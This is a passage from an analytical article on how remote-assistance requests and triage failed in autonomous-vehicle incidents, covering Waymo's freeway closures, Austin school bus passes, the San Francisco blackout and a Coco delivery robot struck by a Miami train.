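Three hundred clean results would be only moderately good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The results also have to come from different closures, because when the layout causes the error, a thousand cars driving correctly past the same cones provide little more evidence than one. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, and the first autumn entries on its list date from October. If the summer really was free of incidents, it could have looked like success even though the cars had met few difficult closures.

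Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal. In late November, the company was still working on a permanent fix for closed freeway lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways is the only correction so far that does not depend on the cars recognising a closure.

### How the safety record can be good as well

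In its defense, Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury. Potter reports these figures for trips with no human driver. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane events, and it restricted freeway driving in May before filing the recall. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a statement to TechCrunch in which Waymo said it had notified state and federal regulators itself.

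None of this conflicts with a recurring blind spot, because an average gives very little weight to rare situations. Suppose that construction zones account for one in every 1,000 serious crashes by human drivers. Suppose also that a robotaxi has ten times the human rate of serious crashes in those zones, but only 4 percent of the human rate everywhere else. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

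0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.05

In this invented example, a car ten times as dangerous as a person near roadworks still has 95 percent fewer serious crashes overall. Waymo's cars may be nowhere near that dangerous, but no one could tell from the 95 percent figure.

Crash statistics also omit entries into closed lanes that end harmlessly. The 11 autumn entries add nothing to Waymo's serious-crash rate, however close the cars came to a worker. A better measure would be wrong entries per closure passed, compared with the same rate for human drivers, who also drive into roadworks. Waymo's spring report gives neither figure, so its cars may be no worse than human drivers at avoiding closed lanes.

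Even then, fewer crashes overall would benefit passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, but the closed-lane fault would still endanger the small group of workers who rely on cones to keep cars out. The restriction will presumably lead some passengers to switch to human drivers, which means more crashes if Waymo's figures hold on freeways. But Waymo can still operate on surface streets, so California has kept much of the benefit while removing this particular danger, which seems a reasonable trade on the public evidence.

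Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways only after the company gives the DMV enough evidence that they detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other unusual conditions and respond safely, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). As reported, Waymo does not have to show how its remote staff would find out about a car that had failed to recognise such a condition.

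## The Austin school buses: a dangerous situation put as a routine question

One morning in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, sent a question to a remote assistant, and drove on after the assistant gave a wrong answer. The public record includes the question, the answer and what the car did next, whereas nobody outside Waymo knows whether the cars that entered closed freeway lanes requested help.

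This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals, including oncoming drivers on a road like this one.

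An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash. It was daylight and the weather was clear, so poor visibility probably doesn't explain the answer.

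The car asked for help, so this was not a silent failure. It resembles misjudged urgency, but no public information shows how Waymo's triage software ranked the request, and a higher rank would not have corrected the answer. The weakness was in the request itself, which presented a decision about driving past children as a question about what was in a picture.

### What the question left out

The assistant's answer in effect gave permission to drive, although the question was purely factual. The NTSB does not describe the assistant's training or the rest of the assistant's screen, so the assistant may have known more about the stakes than the question's wording conveyed.

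The difference matters because the two possible errors are so unequal. After a wrong "yes", the car waits for no reason. After a wrong "no", it drives past a bus that is loading children. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the second error is 1,000 times as bad as the first, and let p be the probability that the signals are active. Driving on is then the better choice only if

p × 1,000 < (1 − p) × 1, which means p < 0.1 percent.

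An assistant who is 90 percent sure that the signals are off should therefore keep the car stopped. But if asked only whether the signals are active, the same assistant could reasonably answer "no".

The question also covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "no" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that the signals were off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant could choose "not sure". Without that option, an assistant who can't tell has to guess yes or no, and one of those answers releases the car.

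Even the word "signals" may have been unhelpful, because the bus's strobing lights can look dark in a single image or a very short clip. The question did not mention the stop arms, which stay visible while extended.

### The four cars that had already passed

By the time the assistant replied, four other drivers had passed the bus. The assistant, watching from Michigan, might have concluded that those drivers had a better view and saw no reason to stop. This is conjecture, because nobody has published the assistant's reasons.

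The inference would have been poor in any case. Drivers pass school buses illegally often enough that Austin's school district has put cameras on its buses, and Education Week (2026) reports that some security videos show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles. One driver who passes may also encourage the next, so four passing cars are weaker evidence than four independent decisions. The first three cars may also have blocked the Waymo's view of the stop arms, since their lane lay between it and the bus.

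According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB describes the events in that order but does not say that one caused the other. If the passing vehicles did prompt the question, their drivers may have misled both the car's software and the person meant to check it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

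After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a car stay still until a remote assistant has looked at the scene. The car in Austin stayed still until the assistant released it. The children would have been safer if the car had lost its connection and waited instead of reaching the assistant.

### Which of the earlier passes involved a request

The Austin Independent School District recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Atlanta's public schools reported six more cases between May and 11 November (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes an Austin case in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was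 crossing the street. Waymo told the Austin television station KXAN that its cars had proceeded cautiously, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

There is no public count of how many of these 25 cars asked for help. In a letter dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the time of each request for remote assistance and all video of any remote assistant's involvement. It also asked how the car or an assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January to reply, and its answers do not appear to be public.

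Waymo's own explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is the best available clue. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car yielding to a stopped school bus could now wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and then drive on to clear the way.

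No person is involved in this sequence. The software had found a reason to move, so it had no uncertainty to report. Most of the passes with this cause were therefore probably silent failures, though Waymo does not say so directly, and some of the cars may have sent a request at some point.

The explanation also covers only some of the cases. Waymo links 12 citations to the defect. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 cases would still have no published cause. Any Atlanta pass from before the August release also has no published cause. An assistant could have been involved in some of these unexplained cases.

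### The recall and the passes that followed

Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. With the correction, the car no longer puts clearing the way above staying still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

In a letter of 20 November, the school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district official said the company "refused to cease operations" at those times, according to CBS News. The pass on 12 January happened during the morning hours that the district had specified.

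By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB is also examining a 14 January pass involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March pass to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Neither account mentions whether the car requested help.

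The correction may have worked as Waymo intended on 12 January, since the car stopped and did not move off by itself to clear the way. But the new rule applies to a school bus with active signals, and the assistant had just told the car that this was not one. If the software accepted that answer, the rule no longer required the car to stay stopped. The NTSB has not published how the software used the answer, so this is an inference from the order of events.

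On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later passes, so the query is not a finding that the correction failed. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

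That majority is hard to reconcile with the public count of 25 passes in Austin and Atlanta before the correction was complete and only a few afterwards. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that haven't been made public, or it leaves out many of the earlier ones.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If true, this is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where cameras are likely to record a car that passes a bus. But the period includes the summer holidays, and unrecorded passes produce no citations. The NTSB was still investigating in November.

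### Evidence from cameras on the buses

Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, School Transportation News reports. The cameras photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. Under a city ordinance, the vehicle's registered owner receives the penalty. For these cars, the owner is Waymo LLC.

The school bus cameras are a valuable check on remote assistance because they are independent of Waymo. In Waymo's own log, the exchange of 12 January could look like a success, because the car sent a question, a person answered and the trip continued. The bus camera could show that the answer was wrong, but not that there had been a question, so the wording of the exchange presumably came from Waymo, which is a party to the NTSB investigation.

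Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because of these cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on people seeing a car pass a bus. The higher count in Austin is therefore not evidence that the cars behaved worse there, since other cities may have had passes that nobody saw.

Waymo could find such events itself. Its monitoring detected a car passing a school bus on 22 September 2025, which led to no citation, and in October its engineers were already studying a rise in the number of passes. This kind of monitoring should work well when the car's data show an extended stop arm. It might miss a case where a person has told the car that there is no active school bus, unless someone also reviews the person's answers.

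A stop-arm camera records only the cars that fail to stop, so it can't provide the rate of illegal passes. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but that figure does not count illegal passes. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus rules, but the article does not include the calculation. Checking that estimate would require the number of stopped school buses the cars had met, another figure NHTSA requested in December.

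### Whether the assistant was only giving advice

The title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) sums up the company's view of remote assistance. In an earlier statement, Waymo (2025) said the car "does not rely solely on the inputs it receives" and is in control at all times. The truck company Aurora took a similar position in its reply to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, citing industry guidance under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions, including the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road.

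The newsletter Changing Lanes defends this arrangement by comparing it to air traffic control. If an assistant's guidance does not match what the car detects, the car can request clarification or reject the guidance and stay where it is.

Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants* replies that assistants perform parts of the driving task when they decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus or whether a traffic light is red. They have a role in safety, even though they are not ordinary drivers. Waymo told the US Senate that its vehicle is "always in charge" of driving. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that a car can be in charge while a person does some of the work.

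In an earlier example, a Waymo entered a junction against a red light after a remote operator gave it bad advice. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. Koopman notes that no injuries were reported.

The companies' description is accurate but incomplete. Nobody in Michigan steered the car, and its software chose the speed and path. Its collision avoidance was presumably still running, as Waymo's recall report says of the earlier passes, and the car would probably have braked for a child it could see. But drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them in time.

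The car's ability to reject an assistant's advice is a safeguard when the car can check that advice. If an assistant draws a route through a parked van, for example, the car's sensors can detect the van. The safeguard is much weaker when the car requests help because it can't classify what it sees, since it then has little basis for rejecting the answer. According to the NTSB, on 12 January the car accepted a person's answer about the road and drove on without sending a second request. This fits Koopman's description better than the companies'.

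Saying that the remote assistant has a safety role doesn't mean blaming the assistant. Waymo chose the question and decided how much weight its software would give to a one-word reply. The inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice, so either the practice or the audit did not prevent this kind of error. According to a lawyer cited in Yoshida's *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, statutes that define the automated system as the driver also leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear.

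### What a better question would have shown

A safer version might read: "The car will drive past this vehicle if you answer no. Are its red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?" It would include "can't tell" as a third answer, and the car would proceed only after a clear "no."

The assistant would also need the car's evidence, such as the images in which the software had detected a bus, a light or a stop arm, and its confidence level. The time would have helped too, since a school bus is likely to be loading at 7:55 on a Monday morning in term. People may simply agree with the software's estimate. Waymo could reduce this risk by taking the assistant's answer first and showing the software's evidence only if that answer differs from the estimate.

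Assistants would soon ignore a warning that came with every request, so Waymo would have to reserve it for the few where a mistake could have severe consequences. Those requests can be hard to identify, but this question contained the words "school bus", so a simple list of dangerous subjects would have been enough to flag it.

The software could use the same list to send a "no" to a second person, who would check the live video without seeing the first answer. A "yes" would not need a second check, because a wrong "yes" only causes a wait. The second check takes staff time, and the second person may make the same mistake if the view is misleading, as it could have been while cars were driving between the Waymo and the bus.

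Waymo could also have the car wait at first, without sending a question to a person, for the bus's lights to go off and its stop arms to fold. A bus usually finishes picking up children within a minute or two, so in most cases the car could then drive on without help. Sometimes a car would misclassify a parked bus as loading and block a lane, and it would then have to send the question anyway.

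## The San Francisco blackout: when too many minor requests arrive at once

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent so many requests at once that some of them stood in the road waiting for a response. In the Austin case, a person did respond to the car but gave the wrong answer.

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked a person to confirm what it already planned to do, which Waymo calls a confirmation check, and waited at the intersection for a reply.

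Waymo (2026) gave the order of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation checks rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Waymo doesn't fully explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, attributed it to the scale of the blackout as it lasted into the evening and to the cars' caution at dark signals. Nightfall may also have made crowded intersections harder to judge, since the sun set a few minutes before 5 pm, but Waymo doesn't mention this.

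### What the figures count

Waymo robotaxis stalled 1,593 times during the blackout. Only 829 Waymo cars spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stalled more than once. Many accounts instead report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, including one from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), published after a city committee questioned the company on 2 March.

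The state regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. The total also counts a car that blocked a lane for two minutes the same as one that blocked it for an hour. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no times in its answer.

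More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved a car 62 times and that first responders moved one twice. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. Waymo had at first refused to give the regulator any stoppage numbers, calling them trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

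Waymo says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. KQED misreads this figure as the total staff, reporting that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators" for about 3,000 vehicles. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, so the company must have several times 70 assistants in total. Seventy on duty means about one for every 43 cars, though the cars are not all on the road at once. The number on duty during the blackout isn't public.

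### How a backlog builds up

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. An example of overload therefore has to use invented numbers.

Suppose 15 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 10. After an hour,

requests waiting = (15 − 10) × 60 = 300

wait for a new request = 300 ÷ 10 = 30 minutes

The staff have worked without a pause and answered two thirds of the requests, but a car that sends one now will wait half an hour. If arrivals then drop to five a minute, the backlog will take another hour to clear. If only nine requests a minute had arrived from the start, no lasting backlog would have formed. A modest rise in requests can therefore do little harm for hours, then cause long delays once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

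Stalled cars also create new requests, because they slow the traffic around them and some of the other robotaxis that get stuck in it send requests of their own. Late answers therefore increase the number of new requests.

Waymo's cars also normally shorten the queue by resolving requests themselves, but they probably couldn't do this during the blackout. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a person answers. If cars withdraw nine requests out of ten, staff who can answer 10 a minute can handle 100 arriving each minute. But a car that asks for confirmation at a dark signal waits for the answer, and if every car does that, the same staff can handle only 10. A company that plans its staffing around ordinary days could therefore be badly short of people even if the number of requests barely rises.

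Something like this may help explain why Waymo's public figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose its cars made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the company suspended service, and sent a request at every one. That is about 20 requests a minute. Seventy assistants could answer 70 a minute even if each request took a full minute, and Waymo says the average answer takes "a matter of seconds". So the requests must have come in a much sharper burst than this average suggests, or few assistants were available for them, or the answers took far longer than usual. Waymo's staff also serve other cities, and an assistant can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them for.

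Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possibility, labeled as speculation, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith suspects that companies have poor systems for assessing, queuing and reassigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog but has published little about how it managed the queue.

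### Why ranking could not clear it

Triage software sets the order in which requests are answered, but it doesn't add capacity to answer them. If every request takes equally long to answer, changing the order doesn't change the total waiting time.

Ranking can still help a lot when a few requests are more urgent than the rest. Suppose three of the 300 waiting cars are blocking fire engines. If the software identifies those three, staff can answer them first, in about 20 seconds, and everyone else waits 20 seconds longer. If all 300 requests have the same low label, the software can sort them only by arrival time, so the three cars are scattered through the queue and wait about 15 minutes on average.

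The blackout was probably close to the second case. A car on an empty street and a car in front of a fire engine could both send the same request about a dark traffic signal. Each request was minor by the car's own assessment. A low rank would have been correct for nearly all of them, but it would have misjudged the urgency of the few that mattered.

The city's emergency dispatchers had some of the missing information, but they couldn't get through either. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company that a Waymo was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*. Four more messages about stalled cars followed over the next three hours.

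Waymo said the surge in requests slowed its responses to both cars and hotline calls, SFCTA reports. That makes the surge a common-cause failure, since it delayed both the cars' requests and the calls that could have shown which cars to help first.

Urgent calls can also go unanswered when there is no citywide emergency. Elliot Slade was in one of the Waymos that entered a closed freeway lane in May 2026. He pressed the car's support button as it drove past workers, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway, Slade said in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

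### Cars that block other cars

Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the traffic light outside his apartment. Smith points out that clearing a jam like that may require freeing particular cars before others, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

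If three cars are stalled in a single lane with an ambulance behind them, the software scores each car's urgency separately, and only the last car reports the ambulance.

| Car | Position | Own score | Own score plus the scores of cars behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the dark signal | 1 | 12 |
| B | Behind A | 1 | 11 |
| C | Behind B, just ahead of the ambulance | 10 | 10 |

C's own score puts it at the top of the queue. An assistant answers within seconds, but C can't move because B is in front of it. A and B are still among 300 routine requests, so the ambulance could wait up to half an hour behind a car that the software correctly marked as urgent. The assistant's time is also wasted, and C may have to send another request when it reaches the signal.

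In the last column, each car's score includes the scores of all the cars it is holding up. A now comes first, then B, then C, and all three rank above the routine requests. At ten answers a minute, the staff could deal with the whole lane in about 20 seconds.

Adding up scores doesn't help when the cars form a loop. If four cars around a block each stop the next from moving, none is at the front, and answering their requests in any order changes nothing. Someone has to notice the loop and get one car to back up or turn out of it.

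Either way, the software needs information about where vehicles are on the street. Waymo knows where its own cars are, which would be enough to spot several of them at one intersection. Human drivers and ambulances are harder to locate, because only the cars' sensors or people at the scene can show where they are. Waymo's assistants usually see little of this information, because each takes one request from a shared pool, spends a few seconds on it, and then takes another that may come from a different city. Assigning all the stalled cars at an intersection to one person would be a simple improvement that wouldn't need a new scoring formula.

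Firefighters have seen the same problem outside the blackout. Sam Gebler, who heads their union in San Francisco, told KQED that when several Waymos drive in a line and the first one gets confused, the others "turn into paperweights" and block the road (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

### When an ambulance needs the lane

A stopped car can become dangerous without changing in any way. Suppose a Waymo sends a confirmation check at 5:30 pm and waits in its lane. A low rank is reasonable, because only a few drivers have to go around it. At 5:35 an ambulance comes up behind it and can't get past. The car's request and rank haven't changed, but each further minute of delay could now lead to someone's death.

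Priority aging, which raises a request's rank as it waits, would not move this car ahead of the cars around it, because they have been waiting just as long. The software needs new information about the ambulance. The car might detect the siren and send a second request, or the city might supply the information directly.

At least three Waymos hindered emergency services during the blackout, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. The true number could be higher, because the city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that San Francisco's records cannot fully show how the cars affected emergency response. Waymo's filing mentions only the two cars that first responders moved by hand.

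Even when a stalled car's request reaches the front of the queue, the car may not get moved. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

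### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars to cross dark intersections there without sending a confirmation check. In the invented example, cutting arrivals from 15 a minute to 9 would prevent the backlog and let staff focus on the cars in real trouble. This seems the right place to start, because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals, and the checks dated from when Waymo had far fewer cars. A check that delays one car by a few seconds is a sensible precaution, but when hundreds of cars send one at the same time, each check also delays the other cars.

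The correction removes a human check when the streets are unusually disordered. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's hand signals. A confirmation check could still be worth the wait at these intersections.

Waymo also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about failed signals rise suddenly. On 20 December, it suspended service almost an hour after requests surged. In the invented example, the backlog after 55 minutes is 275 requests, and a new request waits more than 27 minutes. An alert after five minutes would have gone off when the backlog was 25 requests and the wait was two and a half minutes. But an alert helps only if the company acts on it. Waymo had known about the outage all afternoon, and had begun returning some cars to depots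 at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that Waymo did not pause service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

Zoox told Markey that it watches how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This limits the backlog before it forms, whatever causes the requests. It works less well for cars already on the streets, which still have to find somewhere to go.

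The other changes are harder to judge. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company promised an always-open line of communication during large events. A state law in force since July requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. SFCTA also reports that Waymo was creating "a triage-type of system for prioritizing operational issues", but doesn't explain whether it would rank requests from cars, calls from the city, or both.

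Two city departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, which mark emergency scenes, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo drove into a marked area in December and a firefighter had to deal with it. The notices would have been relevant in that case, but they would help less with an ambulance stuck several streets away.

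### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the northern waterfront for a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymos got stuck among them. This is weak evidence that Waymo's corrections failed, because nobody has documented what stopped the cars.

Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreeing to limit where people could order its cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles, The Star reports. Reports of stalled Waymos still reached the centre more than two hours before the show. Several cars ran out of battery, tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and the stalled cars stayed in place for two hours. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the event, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*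 (2026).

Waymo blamed extreme congestion and "a number of factors", and declined to say how many cars were affected. Congestion was certainly part of it. One bus passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes, so a human driver might not have done much better. Many people also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help, and that if 100 cars get stuck together, a few dozen assistants can't free them all at once. Either problem could have contributed, but there is no public evidence that the cars lost their connections or that requests backed up that evening.

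The main corrections from December were probably irrelevant to the July jam, which involved crowds and traffic. Giving cars information about a blackout means they need fewer answers at dark signals, and an alert triggered by requests about failed signals would not have gone off in July. Better contact with the city did apply. Waymo had a representative with city officials, which may have helped them report stalled cars, but it didn't get tow trucks through the traffic. Waymo points out that it has supported other big events, including World Cup matches, without such trouble.

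One incident that night looks more like a silent failure. Rose Peterson was riding in a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection when a man lit a firework in the road. The car drove over the firework as it exploded and kept going until it stalled at another intersection. Nobody was hurt. If the car did not recognise the firework as a danger, it would not have sent a request about it, and a shorter queue would have made no difference.

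Time mattered more for the stalled cars. Many drove away on their own when the traffic cleared, but others had drained their batteries while idling and needed a tow.

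## The delivery robot on the Miami railway tracks: how waiting turns a minor fault dangerous

On the evening of Thursday 15 January 2026, a food delivery robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami and stayed there until a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The robot belonged to Coco Robotics, which delivers for restaurants, Uber Eats and DoorDash.

Most of the public details come from Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision. He told the news agency Storyful that he saw the robot on the tracks at around 8 pm and that it had been stuck for about 15 minutes when the train came. He also said that an Uber Eats driver "had called the company" to report the robot's location, and that the train arrived within minutes, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026). Fox Business' *Video captures train smashing into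 food delivery robot* (2026) takes "the company" to mean Coco. Coco's statement doesn't mention a call, and the 15 minutes is only Dapelo's estimate.

In *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, local television reporter Knese (2026) places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. Both details are probably wrong. Fox 7 Austin's report, published that Friday afternoon, places the collision on Thursday evening, and Coco's statement is about its Miami service. A letter from Florida congressman Jimmy Patronis (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) also give Miami and 15 January, and nothing points to a second collision.

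Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, told Fox Business that the robot had "experienced a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks" and was not making a delivery. He said the company's robots had been crossing those tracks several times a day and that human "safety pilots" monitor them in real time. Coco promised to review the case.

A failure can be rare per crossing and still be likely over a year. If Coco's robots cross the tracks five times a day and one breaks down there every 2,000 crossings, the company should expect a stranded robot about every 13 months.

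### What happened before the train came

Nobody outside Coco knows whether the robot reported its fault, or how any triage software ranked the report. If the failure cut the robot's power, the operations centre would have lost the connection. If only a wheel motor failed, the robot could have sent an alarm that the software ranked as a routine breakdown, which would be misjudged urgency. A safety pilot may also have noticed at once but been unable to move the robot because its motor was dead.

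In that last case, the most useful response would have been to call the railway. Crossings in the United States have a blue sign with an emergency number for this purpose. None of the reports mentions whether anyone at Coco called Brightline.

Coco's statement doesn't include the number of robots each person watches, so "monitored in real time" could mean one person watching one robot or dozens. Dahiya (2023), in *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes a study in which 39 people supervised simulated robots, and their performance depended mainly on how many robots they had to watch.

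On 28 January, Patronis sent the NTSB seven questions, including whether the collision had triggered federal reporting rules, whether the board was investigating, and whether it was studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings. No answer appears to be public. Mid Bay News' *Powerful Oversight Requested After Brightline Train Slams Into Robot* (2026) reported that the board had released no findings, and on 5 December the AI Incident Database still listed only two news reports. None of the questions covers when Coco learned of the stall or what it did next, so full answers might not explain the 15 minutes.

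### The same fault on a pavement and on a crossing

When a delivery robot breaks down on a pavement, people walk around it, a meal arrives late, and a worker can collect the robot an hour later. If the same fault stops it a few metres further on, it can be in the path of a train, which cannot steer around it and needs a long distance to stop. An alarm that reports only a failed motor would get the same urgency score in both places.

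*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that stopping is a safe fallback only if the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In the incidents it collects, a delivery robot held up a fire engine by hesitating while crossing a road, and robotaxis that pulled over during a storm in Austin partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. On a railway, the surroundings can hardly adapt at all. Senator Markey's office (2025) similarly argued that Tesla's driving software is dangerous when it misses a traffic sign, but that its mistakes at rail crossings can also kill train passengers and rail workers.

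A vehicle that can still move may be able to escape an approaching train, but Coco's robot may not have had that option. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego, then reversed through the lowered crossing gate as a train approached, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The car damaged the gate, but there is no report that the train hit the car. Driving through a barrier is normally a serious error, but here it was probably the best choice left.

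The danger to a robot that can't move depends on how long it waits. Suppose that a train is equally likely to arrive at any minute of the next 30. Then

chance that the train has come = minutes waited ÷ 30

The chance that a train has come is 10 percent after three minutes and 50 percent after 15. As long as no train has come, the risk in each new minute also rises. The chance of a train in the next minute is 1 in 30 at the start, 1 in 15 after 15 minutes, and 1 in 5 after 25 minutes.

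This pattern comes from assuming that a train must pass within half an hour. If trains came at random, the risk in each minute would stay the same, but the total risk would still grow the longer the robot waited.

### How priority aging works

Priority aging takes account of waiting by adding points to a request until someone answers it:

priority = starting score + growth rate × waiting time

If staff can handle one request a minute and a new request scored 10 arrives every minute, they might never answer a request scored 2, because a higher-scored one is always waiting. With aging that adds 1 point for each minute of waiting, the low-scored request reaches 10 after eight minutes, level with the new requests, and staff get to it in about the ninth minute.

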